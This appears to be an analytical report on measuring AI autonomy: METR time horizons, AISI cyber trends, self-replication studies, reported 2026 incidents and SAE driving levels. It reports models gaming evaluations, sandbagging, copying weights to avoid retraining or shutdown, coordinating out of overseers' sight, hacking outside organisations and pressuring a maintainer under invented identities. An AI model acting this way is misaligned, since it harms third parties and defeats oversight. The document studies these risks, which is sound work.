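The best-known measure of this ability is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. For instance, the geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5.

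METR then has an agent attempt each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours, and the curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. (These numbers are invented.) The predicted chance of success is

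p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × d)),

where d is how many times the task's length would have to double to reach 8 hours. For a 2-hour task, d is 2 and p is 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 77%. For a 32-hour task, d is −2 and p is 1 / (1 + 3.32), or about 23%.

| Task length for a skilled person | d | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 | 92% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 77% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 32 hours | −2 | 23% |
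| 128 hours | −4 | 8% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 37 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two and a half minutes. So a model with an "8-hour horizon" is far from able to do a day's work reliably. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can keep running. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent could therefore clear a month's backlog of small server jobs overnight and still have a horizon of one hour. This limits the horizon's use as a measure of unsupervised work, since a lot of that work consists of small jobs.

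### Horizons in 2026

In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of 228 tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its analysis. In June, METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours by its standard method, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

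METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because the models can already do most of its tasks. In January, the test had only 31 tasks that would take a person 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If a developer had set a threshold at 16 hours, this test could not have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it.

The problem has probably got worse since then. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

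METR also estimates how quickly horizons double. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same for hacking tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The firm Lyptus Research has also applied METR's method to hacking, as The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Evaluator and tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
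|---|---|---|---|
| METR, mostly software | 50% | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, mostly software | 50% | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, mostly software | 50% | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| AISI, hacking | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

METR later estimated the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored lower on the new set and recent ones scored higher. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

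A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to about 35, 60 or 130 hours by early December, depending on which of METR's three doubling times is used. All three figures are far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

AISI's trend is just as uncertain. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. The February estimate also assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

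Two models have since reached the ceiling of AISI's hardest test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because the earlier model always failed and its successors always passed, the test shows that hacking ability has grown but can't show by how much.

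### Is the horizon just general skill?

METR chooses self-contained, well-specified tasks that a computer can score. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence of skill at programming and similar work, but weaker evidence that a model could run a business or a fraud by itself.

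METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that it fails long tasks mainly because some need a skill it lacks, rather than because they are long. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set of tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it mainly failed because longer work gives it more chances to slip up, it should have succeeded about half the time on most of these tasks.

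Horizons also depend on the subject. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks but about 3 hours on Lyptus Research's hacking tasks, although the tests also differ in other ways. If autonomy were a single ability that carried over from one kind of work to another, the two figures should be closer together. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

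Other evidence, on planning, persistence and recovering from mistakes, suggests that autonomy is distinct from general skill. A model could be good at every step of a job and still fail because it doesn't notice that one step went wrong. Retrying failed steps can make success much more likely even if the model gets no better at any of them, as in the earlier break-in example. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

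Claude Opus 4.5's results somewhat support this side. Its first published 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.4 per doubling, flatter than in the invented example. So the model had improved on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But this may be a quirk of one model and a small set of long tasks, since METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons overall.

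It would be better to test whether models with the same general skill still differ on long tasks. AISI has done something close to this for hacking. It tests specific skills with short tasks, and tests autonomous work separately with simulated networks that take many steps to attack. GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model with public weights, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks.

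This suggests that long autonomous work requires something that short tasks don't test. But the gap is small, because Anthropic released those two Claude models less than three months apart. This is also only one comparison in one field, so a study that compared agent scores with general benchmarks across dozens of models would be much more convincing.

METR currently uses general benchmarks as a substitute when its own test fails. It considered none of its horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, so it relied on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This inference is reasonable only if ability on long tasks closely follows general skill.

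The score also depends on things outside the model. When METR switched the software around the model and ran the same tasks, GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes were within the margin of error, but METR found that GPT-4o really did score higher with the old software.

The token budget may matter more. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median attack on AISI's network, almost 30 times the limit AISI used for its February trend. The run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Persistence therefore depends partly on spending, and a developer that tests with a small budget may underestimate what a criminal with a larger one could do.

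A separate threshold for the ability to work alone would probably work much like a threshold for general skill. The parts of autonomy that seem most separable from general skill, such as recovering from errors, would need their own tests.

The time horizon is still useful. A low score can be reassuring even if nobody agrees on what the test measures, because a model that fails at most two-day programming jobs is unlikely to automate AI research. This argument only works while scores are low. METR used it in 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model low-risk for both automated AI research and self-replication.

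### The tests supply the goal

In all of these tests, someone tells the model what to achieve. In its hardened network, AISI told the models only to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of a particular administrator's account. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

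This is good evidence that the models can choose their own means. It doesn't show whether they would choose to attack a network, or what they would do if nobody had given them a goal. AISI's *Technical primer* makes a similar distinction for AI research. It describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

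This distinction is easily lost when test results reach politicians. UK prime minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing toward systems that "could build themselves without human control". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he drew on AISI's research, including its trend in hacking tasks. That trend is strong evidence that models can complete longer attacks, but much weaker evidence about AI systems building themselves, because AISI's staff chose the tasks.

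An evaluator could test self-direction by giving an agent a vague instruction, like the server agent's, and observing which jobs it takes on. But the test would be hard to score, because the best choice often depends on what the owner wanted. It would also measure the agent's inclinations as much as its abilities, and a few words in the instructions can change those inclinations.

### When the model knows it is a test

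METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a model's inclinations can affect a test of its abilities. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer.

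The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the task. But an evaluator worried about hacking might see the cheating as a dangerous skill in itself, since the model found and exploited a weakness without anyone asking it to. Counting it as success would still be wrong, because a model that steals the answer to a 100-hour problem hasn't shown that it can do 100 hours of work.

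Cheating can also escape notice. On tasks longer than 8 hours in METR's January set, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. Estimates for the strongest models depend most on these tasks.

A model that recognizes a test can also do worse on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran one test for sandbagging, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted and adjust its behavior. Forkast reported that the strategy didn't work because the model was completely wrong about what was being measured in about 70% of samples. This is only mildly reassuring, since a better model would presumably guess right more often.

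A model that knows it is being tested may cheat, which makes it look more capable than it is, or sandbag, which makes it look less capable. Sandbagging is the worse problem for a safety threshold, because it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

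### Limiting general capability instead

If autonomy is mostly general skill, developers could set limits on general skill itself. OpenAI's leaders made two proposals along these lines in late November 2026.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring general skill by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. He wants companies to compare their models this way. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2.

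Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, under which developers would commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

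This approach does not require listing every dangerous capability in advance. Perplexity should also be harder for a model to game than a test like METR's, because the model only predicts text and has no tools to cheat with. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one of several measures of progress.

Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. In an invented example, two models predict the same sentence equally well, each with a total log-uncertainty of 8. If one company divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 12, their models score 0.8 and 0.67. The second model then appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone, although it is no better than the first. Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on which texts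 to use.

According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges in the essay that perplexity doesn't account for improvements after a model's initial training. This is a more serious problem for anyone concerned about autonomy. Step-by-step written reasoning, for example, makes models drastically more capable without reducing their perplexity, and agents use it to plan and notice mistakes. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how long they can work alone, and a developer could make a model much more autonomous without getting any closer to the limit.

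On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. By superintelligence, they meant AI that far exceeds human abilities. But they also argued that companies must continue to build smarter AI.

A limit defined relative to human ability requires a measurement that compares models with people. A log-perplexity of 0.7 doesn't indicate whether a model is better than a human engineer, or by how much. METR's time horizon uses a human scale, but it works only for tasks that people can finish and that someone is willing to pay them to do, so it would be of little help with a system that can do things no person can.

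A general limit would also be less targeted than an autonomy threshold. It would apply both to a model that answers chemistry questions and to one that runs a company's servers, even if only the second could act without anyone checking. Developers might accept this if they thought any sufficiently capable model would soon end up in an agent, which is roughly what happens when a company publishes a model's weights.

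## Does autonomy cause harm without other dangerous skills?

Anyone who wants a separate threshold for autonomy has to show that it can lead to severe harm by itself, not only by making skills such as hacking more dangerous. Self-replication is the clearest candidate for a danger that comes from autonomy alone. The best evidence about real harm comes from incidents in 2026 in which agents under test attacked real organizations without being told to.

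### Replication as a danger in itself

OpenAI defines self-replication as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to keep growing, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, whether or not someone instructed it to. The model must be able to do all this without using a capability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. The definition therefore covers a model that spreads by renting servers with the proceeds of fraud, but not one that spreads by breaking into servers, because OpenAI tracks hacking separately.

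But fraud takes skill too, and whether its harm counts as coming from autonomy alone depends partly on which other capabilities a company tracks. OpenAI has no tracked category for deceiving people, while Google's framework has a level for harmful manipulation. The same fraudulent copies might therefore count as a danger of autonomy at OpenAI and a danger of manipulation at Google.

The definition also requires severe harm, which for financial damage means hundreds of billions of dollars. If the average fraud took $10,000 from its victim, the copies would have to defraud 20 million people to reach $200 billion. A few hundred copies running scams would be a police matter, so the argument depends on the number of copies growing very large.

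METR called this danger "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) summarizes METR's threat model as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, which METR treats as a distinct kind of threat. Such agents could do large-scale harm only if their copies survived attempts to shut them down and multiplied until even crude crimes added up to a disaster.

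It is hard for the population of copies to keep growing, because each copy must make more than one new copy on average before someone shuts it down. Suppose each attempt at copying has a 6% chance of success (the numbers here are invented). If each copy manages 10 attempts, it leaves 0.6 new copies on average, and the population dies out. If each manages 20, it leaves 1.2, and the 25th generation is about 95 times as large as the original one. So a modest improvement in skill, or a slightly slower response from defenders, could decide whether the copies disappear or spread.

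Money is another obstacle. Air and colleagues put the price of renting a machine that can run a capable small model at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn roughly $24 to $48 a day to stay online. Honest work might not cover that, because anyone can rent the same machine, run the same public model and offer the same service without having to hide, which would push prices down toward the cost of the machine.

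The copies would probably turn to crime, but making money that way isn't easy either. In a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech, and that they are held back by the difficulty of turning access into money, not of getting access.

Air and colleagues say a model that tries to replicate on its own initiative would face further barriers. It would have to copy out or recreate its weights, and the most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and much more hardware. They don't expect these barriers to last, because small public models are improving quickly and an escaped system might switch to one of them.

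Narayanan and Kapoor also object more broadly that the AI safety community treats rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because it assumes an endless list of things such agents might do. They would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defenses against each, which would also protect people against human criminals. However, this approach only works for risks that someone has identified, and a large population of copies is worrying partly because it could acquire abilities that nobody had tested for.

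### Tests of replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the copying step by itself. They built agents from 32 models and told each agent to replicate itself onto another machine, without explaining how. They mainly chose models with public weights, because a copy of an agent that relies on a company's servers would stop working if the company switched off the model. Each agent had ten attempts, and an attempt succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and responded to requests.

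Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to 70% at 123 billion. Only models above a certain score on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded. This is more evidence that such abilities are hard to separate from general skill.

This is close to a pure test of autonomy, since the agents had to plan, install missing software and work around problems, but didn't have to defraud or hack anyone. The task was also fairly harmless. The researchers gave the agents access to the target, a virtual machine on the researchers' own server. The agents didn't have to pay for it, and nobody was trying to remove them. Moving files to a machine and starting a program there is ordinary system administration, even if the program is the agent itself.

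RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, covers more of what a model would need to replicate itself. Its 20 task families test obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. Black and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20. This standard is generous because, if the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 7% of attempts has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. The benchmark also scores the tasks separately, so a high score doesn't show that a model could do them all in a row.

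AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks progress on 11 of these evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power. They struggled to install themselves on the new machines and keep their access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

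In a May 2026 study, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research did test the whole sequence. The agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its software onto it, and get the copy working. Some models often refused, and Air and colleagues left those runs out of their main results. The table also shows the success rate with refusals counted as failures.

| Model | Release | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
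|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (public weights) | 2026 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (public weights) | 2026 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Their results therefore test the skills involved in self-replication, not self-replication itself. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the initial prompt.

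Chains like this usually failed. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, 19% of attempts succeeded at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the steps are independent, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three.

The targets were also much easier than real ones. Each had a single, simple weakness and no defenses, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. A copy needs a server with powerful graphics chips, and few servers on the public internet have them. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle in the real world. But they didn't tune the models or the agent software for the task, so someone who did might get better results.

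This is the strongest demonstration of replication so far, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's definition, because the agents relied on hacking. It fits better with the view that autonomy makes other capabilities more dangerous. A hacking agent that copies itself is harder to stop than one that doesn't. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a figure from the security firm Mandiant that the typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion.

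Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the quality of such evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently rated 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and would generalize beyond the experiment. Two of the studies tested self-replication. They rated Pan and colleagues' study as weak evidence that models can replicate themselves and RepliBench as weak evidence that models can't, and gave both the same quality scores. Under the review's rules, this conflict makes the evidence "speculative", a term that describes the evidence and not the probability that models will replicate.

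The two studies may not conflict. A model could copy itself to a machine it can already access, as Pan and colleagues found, and still be unable to obtain and keep machines, which RepliBench tests. Uuk and colleagues call the studies complementary but count them as opposed. Uuk and colleagues ended their searches in August 2025 and assessed only models available by the middle of that year. Air and colleagues tested later models, and their results would presumably add to the evidence for replication, though with the same doubts about whether it generalizes.

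### Would a model copy itself without being asked?

By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, even as their scores rose. Other researchers have prompted such attempts by giving models a reason to replicate. In a 2024 experiment described by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested attempted replication when given access to a group of servers and put under pressure to keep a service running.

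Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent doing an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere, though they don't claim that models usually behave this way. In each of these experiments, the researchers built a situation that made copying an obvious move. The results therefore show that a model can take this step on its own, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues raise a similar doubt about research on self-preservation, where a model may be playing a role or solving the problem it was given instead of trying to survive.

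A thief could tell a stolen model to replicate, so the lack of spontaneous attempts to do so matters mainly to people who fear that models will escape on their own. In the 2026 incidents, agents did get out of control without being told to, but they were trying to pass tests, not to survive.

### The incidents of 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* and a later issue of the same newsletter describe the best-known incident. It began when OpenAI's researchers failed to give a model a file it needed for a hacking test, and the model tried to contact other models to ask for it. From May 2026, agents in separate tests left one another messages and helped one another without OpenAI noticing. On July 4, changes that agents had made to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI took away the access they had gained, fixed the system and continued training.

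Within days the agents were communicating again. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. They also hacked other companies and compromised the data of a customer of one further company. Fortune (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical account, reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI identified them only after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI (2026) then had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what the models had done.

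To look for similar cases, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had entered an outside organization's real systems. According to TechSpot, the incidents spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often Claude would misbehave given the chance, because it may have had no working route to the internet in many of the other runs. One model tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a public software repository. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

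Each time, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it real access. The company concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they were doing.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models were deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

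AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm. Agents collaborated in this incident too. One left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

Meta also found that its models had hacked companies during tests, according to the Center for AI Safety. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In a smaller case during ordinary use, a man asked his agent to book him into a gym class, and the agent broke into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list.

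All of these were control incidents, in which an AI agent took a significant action that breached its limits or human oversight without anyone telling it to. The reported harm fell far short of any definition of catastrophe. Companies had intruders in their systems and at least one customer's data was compromised, but there are no reports of deaths or of damage near the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition.

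### Bad alignment, bad security or a bad test?

The Center for AI Safety regards the attack on Hugging Face as an example of misalignment. It points out that AI systems have long cheated to complete tasks, and that recent evaluations suggest GPT-5.6 Sol is particularly prone to this. The Center later reported that records of the agents' reasoning suggest some of them recognized they were going beyond the scope of the test and continued anyway, which is much more worrying than if they had misunderstood their instructions. The Center expects the problem to get worse, because developers are training models to pursue goals persistently and capabilities are improving faster than computer security.

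Differences between models support this reading a little. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that in Anthropic's first three cases, only its most recent model recognized that the target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic warned against concluding much from three isolated incidents. In AISI's exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents built on what it had left behind, so the nine runs are not independent evidence that the models differ in character.

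Security practitioners tend to blame the companies. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, writes that the Hugging Face break-in was more about containment than about the attacker, and that decades-old security fundamentals still decide the outcome. The July outage is good evidence for this. OpenAI learned that its agents had obtained powers they shouldn't have had, and within days the agents were active again. OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its public products, which it hadn't applied to the test, would have identified the agents' behavior as unsafe.

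Narayanan and Kapoor try to combine the two readings. They agree that known methods of control, meaning restrictions and monitoring outside the model, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they think security practitioners are wrong to consider control a solved problem, because the methods will have to improve as agents do. They would spend additional money on control before alignment, and hold companies liable for what their agents do.

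They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise before a model's release. This concession is significant because their earlier argument relied on people choosing to limit an AI system's power, and one of the most experienced companies in the field had not done so properly.

The tests themselves may also have caused some of the behavior. Cyber Daily reports that OpenAI's models were set to refuse fewer requests during the evaluation. Anthropic's and AISI's models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. People had told the models to hack something, and several of the models had reason to think it was a game. Constellation Research describes skeptics who argue that none of it would have happened without prompting. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent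 to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well.

This explanation accounts for much of the behavior, but not all of it. AISI found the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly, and some of OpenAI's agents apparently recognized that they were exceeding the test's scope. The man who wanted to go to the gym wasn't running a hacking test, so test conditions don't seem to be strictly necessary. That evidence is weak, though, because it is a single case and AISI said it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

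These readings mostly describe different parts of the same event. To cause harm, a model needs the ability, a tendency to use it and an opportunity, and the incidents had all three. Alignment researchers focus on the tendency and security practitioners on the opportunity. The companies' responses cover both. Anthropic acknowledged a failure of operational security and said its models are not perfectly aligned. OpenAI's plans include stronger barriers, closer monitoring and more alignment training.

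### How much of the harm came from autonomy?

The incidents give some support for counting autonomy itself as a dangerous capability. Nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, so a developer that had prepared only for malicious users would have been watching for the wrong threat. The agents kept going for days, worked around obstacles and recruited one another to help. A model that gave up after twenty minutes would have done none of this, even if it was good at hacking. AISI lists the agent's persistence among the causes of its incident.

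But the harm came largely through hacking. If OpenAI had run the same tests with agents that were just as persistent and unconcerned about limits, but poor at breaking into computers, they would have failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had also given the agents their overall goal of breaking into computer systems, while the agents chose the targets and methods. Their behavior is still alarming, but it is evidence about agents that pursue an assigned goal by unacceptable means, not about agents that form their own goals.

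An autonomy threshold would probably have added little here. The models involved were strong enough at hacking that their developers were already testing them for it, and any threshold for long unsupervised work would have flagged the same models. The missing information was about the agents' propensities, meaning what they would do when the intended route was blocked and another was open.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider cyberattacks an urgent risk because an agent can carry one out alone from start to finish, which it can't do with most other kinds of serious harm. If they are right, the incidents are strong evidence about autonomous hacking but weak evidence about autonomy in other fields, where an agent would need laboratories, equipment or people's cooperation. Uuk and colleagues found a similar gap in the research. The three studies of agency they rated show models completing ordinary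 tasks by themselves, mostly in programming, but none tests whether this ability carries over to dangerous work.

AISI's most serious case fits this conclusion less well. Its agent wrote malicious code, but the attack depended on persuading a maintainer to accept it, and AISI had never seen agents target real people in this way. A developer that tests only for hacking and biology could miss a model that is good at persuasion. But persuasion would still be a second skill on top of autonomy, and the agent wasn't good enough at it to fool the maintainer.

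An agent with no dangerous skills can still do damage if people give it access to something valuable. The server agent that deletes the wrong backups only has to have the password and make a mistake. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly allowed the AI to carry out transactions such as asset transfers, not just read and analyze data. An agent with such a tool could lose a great deal of money without hacking anyone. The possible loss depends on what the agent's owner has connected it to, so this is a better argument for monitoring permissions than for setting a threshold on the model's ability.

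People also disagree about how reassuring it is that the damage so far has been small. Narayanan and Kapoor expected dangerous behavior to become visible while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and they think the incidents confirm this. AISI is less reassured by its own case. It writes that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow, and that it depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

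## How automated driving is classified and monitored

Governments already monitor self-driving cars, which can act for hours without human direction. They classify the cars by how a person and the machine divide the driving, and monitor them mostly by collecting reports of what goes wrong on the road. A car's class is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and some reports have been much more useful than others.

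### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016 by engineers, defines the standard scale. A system's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who takes over if the system can't continue.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
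|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with the system doing one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system can drive. A Level 4 system can drive only in certain conditions, such as good weather in a mapped city, while a Level 5 system could drive anywhere. US regulators call Levels 1 and 2 driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving.

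The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road the whole time, even if the car steers itself for an hour without a mistake. At Level 3, the driver can look away but has to be ready to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a system for slow highway traffic that alerts the driver to resume driving when the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins.

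The levels don't measure danger. A Level 4 shuttle that circles a university campus at 10 miles per hour is probably less dangerous than a Level 2 car going 75 on a highway while its driver reads email. The levels don't measure skill either, because a system designed to drive without human help is still Level 4 if it drives badly.

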